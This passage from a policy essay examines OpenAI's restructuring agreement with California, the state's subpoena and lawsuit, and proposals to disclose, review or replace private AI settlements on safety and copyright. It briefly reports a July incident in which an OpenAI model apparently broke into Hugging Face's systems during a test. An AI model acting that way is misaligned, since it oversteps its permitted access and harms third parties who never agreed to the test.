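- Five were compliant, including the committee's power to halt releases.
- Eight were "presumed compliant", usually because there was no public sign of a breach.
- Three were potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the supply of staff and resources to the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors.
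- One, on protecting teenagers and others, was partly compliant.
- One, on board committees and conflict-of-interest rules, was uncertain.
- Two, the second director and the annual report, were not yet due.

The eight presumed ratings are more informative than the three critical ones. The critics include lawyers who have followed the restructuring closely, but they could not confirm that the approval right exists, that the meetings with the attorneys general take place or that directors have had their annual training, though OpenAI may well be doing all of this.

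The rating on resources is also based mostly on missing evidence. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and by September it had no chief executive. It had announced staff for grants and general operations but nobody to help the committee oversee the company. Because the committee's members are part-time directors, the lack of support staff is a reasonable worry, but it is not clearly a breach, since the company's duty depends on what the nonprofit says it needs.

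The rating on independence is better supported. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two who joined in July run companies that are OpenAI customers. But the memorandum lets the company's board decide whether a relationship compromises a director's independence, so OpenAI can comply without satisfying its critics.

On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano as the second director. Christiano is an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In announcing the appointment, the foundation said that the attorneys general's engagement had "helped strengthen the governance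 framework".

*OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, called Christiano's appointment the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That is a fair criticism of the agreement, which asked for only two separate directors, but it understates the significance of choosing Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI could have satisfied the agreement by appointing someone less critical.

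**The first annual report seems to be late.** The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the natural deadline was 28 October 2026. OpenAI had not published a report by early September, and none is publicly known to have appeared by early December. OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year. A few weeks' delay would matter little by itself, but this is the only regular report on the mission that the agreement requires OpenAI to make public.

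### What California did after the incident

Bonta responded to the July incident with a subpoena, although the memorandum already entitled him to regular meetings and "timely information". His office opened an investigation in September and announced the subpoena on 1 October to obtain more information about the security of OpenAI's models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Either the memorandum had not given him enough information, or he wanted evidence he could use in court.

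California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta accused the company of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately ..." users, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). He didn't need the memorandum to make that complaint, because an attorney general can sue over inadequate safeguards under general state law, as other states have done in their consumer suits against OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) had no such agreement with OpenAI but still joined a multistate letter to the company about the incident in August. The memorandum may still help California, because its promise that a committee would oversee safety makes it natural to ask what that committee knew.

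OpenAI has also arranged more outside scrutiny than the memorandum requires. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for resolving disputes and publishing results. If the assessors can publish unwelcome findings, the public may learn more from them than from the annual report. But the programme is a pilot, and the memorandum doesn't oblige OpenAI to continue it.

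### Binding duty or weak promise

The case for the agreements is strongest when they are compared with OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, which would have given the nonprofit no special control over the company or its safety decisions. The attorneys general preserved a rule that directors must ignore profit when they decide on safety, and a committee that can stop a release. No US statute then in force required either. Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". OpenAI also can't cancel the memorandum alone, whereas a company can usually rewrite its voluntary safety policy at will.

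The agreements look worse when compared with the structure they replaced. The nonprofit used to control the business at management level and had the right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built. It now has the power to appoint directors and a say over safety and security. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. And the nonprofit has a financial reason to favour speed, because it will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Paragraph 8 forbids the safety committee to consider this incentive, although its members will still know about it.

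California's governor signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, about a month before the memorandum, and the law took effect in January 2026. It applies to all large developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI's rivals, and a company that breaks its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The memorandum doesn't cover those rivals or set a penalty for a breach. But SB 53 doesn't create a body that can halt a release, and it still lets each company write its own framework.

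A dispute in February showed the weakness of that approach. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). In May, OpenAI published a separate, narrower framework for complying with the law. Under the memorandum, Kolter's committee could have delayed the model under any reading of the framework, but it is not known whether the committee considered doing so.

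Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". The memorandum does badly by that standard because, although it is legally binding, it mostly binds OpenAI to a structure whose workings only OpenAI and two state offices can see. The safety terms so far are therefore better described as "a promise with weak monitoring". That could change if OpenAI published the contract behind the approval right and a full account of the committee's decisions, neither of which would require a new agreement.

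OpenAI's planned stock market listing, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner, could test the nonprofit's control. In May 2026, according to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to reconsider whether the agreement provides enough independent oversight and to commission a new valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the listing. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, coalition members Aguilar and Bracy (2026) have since called on the federal securities regulator to get involved. The memorandum gives the attorneys general no veto over a listing. They would get advance notice if the listing weakened the nonprofit's Class N rights, and a lawsuit at that point could again delay OpenAI's plans.

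Other states can't easily copy the arrangement for other AI companies. Google and Meta have never been controlled by a charity, so an attorney general would have no charity to protect when they restructure. The memorandum also has no clause on industry adoption, and a rival would break no promise to California by releasing a model that OpenAI's committee would have stopped.

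## Proposals to disclose, review or replace private deals

A statute could give OpenAI's rivals duties like those OpenAI agreed to with California, and some bills in Congress would come close to doing so. Most proposals are more modest and would leave private deals in place, but make more of them public or let outsiders comment before they take effect. Only some of these proposals would create rules for companies that have signed nothing, while the others would change what companies agree to when they settle.

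### Opening up secret terms

One simple reform would require the parties to an injury settlement to publish its safety terms, while keeping the payment and the family's name private. If Character.AI promised Megan Garcia that it would keep minors out of open-ended chats, the promise would go into a public file. Parents could check whether the company kept it, and other families could ask for the same term. Texas's rule on open court records already exempts the amount paid, so it could serve as a model for publishing the safety terms without the payment. But companies may make fewer safety promises if they have to publish every one.

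Another option is a register of settlements, which the United States already has for some drug patents. Since 2004, makers of brand-name and generic drugs have had to send certain patent settlements to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department within ten business days. The contracts stay confidential, but the FTC has published yearly counts of possible deals in which a brand-name company pays a rival to delay a cheaper drug. It found 40 in the 2012 financial year. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled in an FTC case that such payments can break antitrust law, and the FTC found 21 possible deals in the 2014 financial year.

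A register of AI copyright deals could let researchers test Afiesh's claims about how disputes end, which nobody can do properly now. But publishing prices could also help sellers keep them high. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers charged, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, and the economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard (1997) concluded that the figures had helped sellers avoid undercutting each other. Three record companies could use a price register the same way. Publishing only average prices, after a delay, would reduce this risk.

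A duty to report incidents works regardless of the settlement's terms, because the company has to tell a regulator what happened. Carmakers already have such a duty. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would create one for developers of the most advanced models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. But that law focuses on catastrophic risks, so the death of one teenager after months of chatbot conversations would probably not count. Covering cases like Garcia's would require a broader definition of an incident and a reporting duty that also applies to smaller companies.

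Companies may respond to reporting duties by doing less to look for harm. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Designing Technology Remedies* that technology companies are already cutting internal research on harm because plaintiffs use it as evidence. The report, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Tech Justice Law and a centre at the University of Southern California, draws on nearly 100 court orders and settlements. It recommends requiring companies to measure harm, so that they cannot avoid learning about it.

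The report also recommends public archives of company documents. Minnesota's 1998 tobacco settlement created one, as did the national tobacco agreement and later settlements with opioid companies and the e-cigarette maker Juul. The University of California, San Francisco hosts these collections, and hundreds of publications have drawn on them. A chatbot maker would pay an independent institution to host its documents, and the settlement would set rules for private information, trade secrets and legally privileged material. Privacy would be a harder problem than it was with tobacco, because the central evidence may be a child's conversations.

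The archives Chapman and colleagues cite came mostly from cases brought by states. Families may settle without insisting on an archive, and even Garcia's case, which Tech Justice Law helped bring, ended on secret terms.

### Giving outsiders a say

The best working model of outside review is the Tunney Act, which covers settlements of civil antitrust suits brought by the US Justice Department. Congress passed it in 1974, after the Nixon administration settled cases against the conglomerate ITT amid reports that an ITT company had pledged money for the Republican convention. The procedure has four main steps:

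1. The department publishes the proposed consent judgment, with a statement explaining the case, the expected effect on competition and the alternatives it considered.
2. Anyone can comment for 60 days, and the department must respond publicly.
3. The defendant discloses most of its contacts with the government about the deal.
4. A judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. The judge may hear witnesses, appoint experts or let outsiders take part.

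The Tunney Act has made settlements more open but has rarely changed them. In 1995 Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve a settlement with Microsoft, partly because it ignored practices the government had left out of its complaint. An appeals court reversed the decision and gave the case to another judge. In 2019 Judge Richard Leon heard witnesses, including critics, on the merger of the pharmacy chain CVS and the insurer Aetna. He then approved the settlement unchanged, about nine months after the companies had merged.

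The Tunney Act doesn't apply to settlements by states. If it had covered Meta's agreement, which a judge approved on the day she received it, teenagers, parents and rival companies would have had 60 days to comment. The delay might have done little harm, because Meta had six months to make most of the changes. A comment period might have drawn attention to the confidential audits before the judge approved them.

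No court reviewed OpenAI's non-objection agreements, so comments on such a deal would have to go to the attorney general. California's attorney general must already hold a public meeting before deciding whether a nonprofit hospital can be sold to a for-profit company. Extending that law to other large charities would have given groups such as EyesOnOpenAI a formal hearing before Attorney General Bonta signed, though he could still have rejected their advice.

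An outsider's power in court depends on their role. A friend of the court, or amicus, can file a brief but can't appeal. An intervenor joins the case and can usually present evidence and challenge the result. Two objectors used the right to appeal to overturn the Clearview settlement, but that right also lets people delay a good deal in the hope of being paid to drop the appeal. In class actions, federal judges have had to approve such payments since 2018, and a wider right to intervene would need a similar safeguard.

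Judges could not review every private settlement this way, and the parties could avoid review by settling before anyone sued. Wider review makes the most sense for agreements that a public official signs. Even then, review would only produce better settlements, since a judge could have rejected Meta's deal but could not have written rules for TikTok.

### Replacing deals with copyright rules

Afiesh gives Congress three options for AI training: make it fair use by statute, require transparency and let owners opt out, or do nothing.

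A law authorising AI training would defeat the licensing-market argument as it applies to training. Several AI developers have asked the White House for such a law, according to Public Knowledge. Japan and Singapore already have broad exceptions. Singapore's also overrides contracts, so a company with lawful access to a work can train on it even if the licence forbids this. Copyright owners would then lose income from training licences but could still sell access and display rights, which many of the news deals include.

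In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the Trump administration treated AI training as fair use but left the question to the courts, and suggested that Congress explore voluntary licensing (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*). It has not asked for a statute.

A 2019 European Union directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner opts out, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. Disclosure is partly meant to help owners enforce their rights or ask for a deal, so it should lead to more licences and settlements. Critics cited by Jurcys and Fenwick doubt that individual authors will gain much. Authors may not know how to opt out, and they can't easily remove copies of their books that other people have posted online.

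Public Knowledge opposes the American bills, which go further than Afiesh's second option. It warns that the TRAIN Act's subpoenas could encourage thousands of nuisance suits. Another bill would require consent before training, which Public Knowledge argues would make the United States the most restrictive place in the world to develop AI.

**Licences without individual bargaining.** A compulsory licence lets anyone use a work at a price set by law, whether or not the owner agrees. The United States has had one for recording songs since 1909. It made cover versions easy, but the original rate of two cents a copy stayed in force until 1978, while consumer prices rose roughly sevenfold. Congress could keep an AI licence's rate from becoming outdated by having a tribunal revise it regularly, as one now does for songs. Unlike a private deal, a compulsory licence for AI would bind owners and developers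 who had never negotiated with each other.

Collective licensing still leaves room for some bargaining. In the United States, antitrust settlements with the government have governed the market for licensing public performances of songs since 1941. These consent judgments bind two collecting societies, ASCAP and BMI. If a society and a radio station can't agree on a fee, a federal judge can set one. An AI licensing society might need similar supervision, because a group that controls most books or songs could charge far too much.

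Under an extended collective licence, which Nordic countries have used since the 1960s, a collecting society's deal also covers copyright owners who never joined the society, unless they opt out. Licensees therefore don't have to find every owner, but the licence treats silence as consent, which was one of Judge Chin's objections to the Google Books settlement. A legislature can impose that rule on absent owners more legitimately than the parties to a lawsuit can.

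Governments are considering several of these models:

| Place | Proposal or rule | Can an owner refuse? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Copying allowed unless the owner opts out; developers summarise their training material | Yes, by opting out | In force; members of the European Parliament want stronger rules |
| United Kingdom | Training exception with an opt-out | Yes, by opting out | Government dropped its preference for this in March 2026 |
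| India | Compulsory licence with royalties based on revenue | No | Government committee's proposal, December 2025 |
| Australia | Protection for companies that pay into a fund or sign enough deals; statutory and extended collective licences also considered | Depends on the version | No bill published by 2 November 2026 |

In January 2026, members of the European Parliament backed a presumption in favour of copyright owners, which AI companies could rebut only by disclosing enough about their training data. Authors can't see that data, so the presumption would shift much of the burden of proof from them to the companies.

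India's plan would replace private deals most completely. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully obtained, and a central body would collect royalties and divide them among owners. Developers would pay only once their AI systems earned money, which would help start-ups. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, dissented, preferring a copyright exception without compulsory payment. Owners would lose the right to refuse the use of their work for training, and someone would still have to decide how much of a chatbot's revenue should go to each owner, such as a novelist or a newspaper.

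Australia ruled out a free exception for text and data mining in October 2025. Eleven months later, leaked proposals suggested that the government might allow AI training on local work after all, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). A letter to the prime minister from the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other owners' groups describes one reported version, in which an AI company would gain protection by reaching a set number of deals. If the final bill takes that form, an author could lose a claim because the company had signed contracts with other people, without a judge having to treat those contracts as evidence of a market.

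The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), another owners' group, warns that the market for voluntary licences would cease. That is likely for training licences if companies can get the same right more cheaply from the government, but less likely for access and display licences. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reports that a former head of Australia's competition regulator also wants the government to reconsider, favours negotiations or court intervention, and warns of a constitutional challenge.

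Australia's 2021 News Media Bargaining Code allowed the government to designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate with news publishers and accept an arbitrator's decision if talks failed. Google and Facebook signed confidential deals, reportedly worth around A$200 million a year, and avoided designation. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would not renew its deals. The threat of regulation raised money for publishers quickly but did not establish a standard price or a lasting duty to pay.

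A narrower proposal in the legal literature would provide a fallback licence only when three conditions hold: the material has demonstrable value for AI training, its owner has good reason to withdraw it if nobody pays, and the cost or difficulty of negotiating prevents a voluntary deal.

Suppose two people run a website about repairing old pianos, and AI answers have taken most of their visitors. They might qualify for a standard, non-exclusive licence if their articles improve a model's answers, they would otherwise put the site behind a paywall, and a contract would cost more to negotiate than it would earn. The licence would pay them and keep the material available. The New York Times would probably fail the third condition because it has already made a deal with Amazon. Government reports would fail the second because agencies will publish them anyway.

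This would leave most existing deals alone, which is attractive, but the first condition is hard to apply. Removing one small website from a huge training set may make no measurable difference to the model, so an agency would have to judge whole categories of material. Large publishers would have a strong incentive to argue that their material belonged in one.

### Making developers liable

Other bills would settle some of the questions that the chatbot injury cases left open:

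- **The SAFE AI Act** would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
- **The AI LEAD Act** would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.
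- **The Trump America AI Act**, Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It would create binding safety standards and put government evaluators inside AI companies. Two rival proposals, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, rely on independent organisations for testing. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

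The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how third-party liability could change what an injured company must prove. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless in testing its models. Under the SAFE AI Act, depending on the final wording, it might have to show only that a model had caused the damage. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI governing the test, so it could not bargain over the risk beforehand.

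Such a law would probably still lead to settlements. In the earlier example of a $100 million claim with costs of $5 million on each side, a statute that raised the plaintiff's chance of winning from 40 to 90 percent would move the range of settlements that benefit both sides from $35–45 million to $85–95 million, without changing its width. But a public rule would now set the price, and it would give developers that have never been sued the same reason to take care. If liability is too broad, developers may also withhold useful products, which is McGinnis's objection to strict liability.

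Other bills would instead limit developers' liability. The RISE Act would give developers a liability shield if they publish model specifications, while professionals who use AI tools would remain responsible for their advice, as PYMNTS reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would limit frontier developers' liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and transparency report. A qualifying agreement with a federal agency would count as compliance, so a company could use terms it negotiated with that agency as a defense against claims by victims who had no part in the talks.

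The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, argued for a new approach. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. It allows claims for death and medically recognised psychological harm without proof of carelessness. A European family suing over a new chatbot should therefore not have to argue, as Garcia did, that software can be a product.

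*Designing Technology Remedies* accepts the lawsuits and proposes ways to improve their outcomes. For chatbots, it recommends that minors get a version without human-mimicking features by default. It also suggests banning replies that use emotional manipulation to keep users talking. An independent monitor would oversee compliance, and companies would have to stop rewarding staff for results that depend on the harmful behaviour. Opioid settlements did this by ending bonuses tied to sales volume.

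The most useful idea may be a long experiment in which the company exempts one group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and compares them with everyone else. This could reveal slow effects that a two-week product test would miss. However, if a change makes the product safer, the exempt group goes without it, so a monitor would need the power to end the experiment early.

Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that compliance reports can become formulaic, that police monitors have had uneven results, and that staff training has not been shown to change product design. They also think attorneys general and regulators are better placed than private plaintiffs to supervise measurement over many years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* applies this thinking to Meta's settlement, with nine recommendations for judging whether it measurably reduces risks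 to young people.

Better settlement terms can spread without a statute. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in "The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy" (2014) that company lawyers study the FTC's privacy settlements much as they would study court decisions. Chatbot settlements could have the same influence if their terms were public. Still, a company that ignored those terms would be taking a legal risk, not breaking the law as it would by ignoring a statute.

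### The case for leaving deals alone

An advantage of Afiesh's third option, doing nothing, is that private deals are fast. Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 licences between content owners and AI companies by April 2026, less than three years after the Associated Press signed with OpenAI. By contrast, most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until July 2028 if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027.

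Deals are also easier to reverse than statutes. A news licence that turns out badly may expire in three years, and Disney and OpenAI abandoned their deal after about three months. Statutes can outlast the technology they describe. The Audio Home Recording Act was seven years old when the Ninth Circuit held that it didn't cover a portable MP3 player, because the device copied files from a computer. CEPA expects AI legislation to have the same problem, with rigid rules that become obsolete and more litigation over what they mean.

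The parties to a private deal know things that legislators don't. A publisher knows which parts of its archive sell, and an AI company knows which material improves its products. They can also try flat fees, payment per use or a share of revenue, and drop what fails. A legislature that set one price in 2023 would probably have based it on training, because retrieval was not yet so important to news deals.

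These advantages go mainly to the parties to a deal. Other publishers and lawmakers learn little from confidential deals, a licence can influence a fair use ruling long after it expires, and training is hard to undo. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for licences between large companies that can protect their own interests, especially while Judge Stein and the appeals courts are still considering fair use.

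The case for private deals is much weaker for safety, because the people at risk often have no chance to negotiate. A teenager can't bargain over a chatbot's design, and a company whose systems an AI model breaks into during a test may never have heard of the test. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They acknowledged that voluntary agreements had made AI development more visible, but warned that these agreements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".
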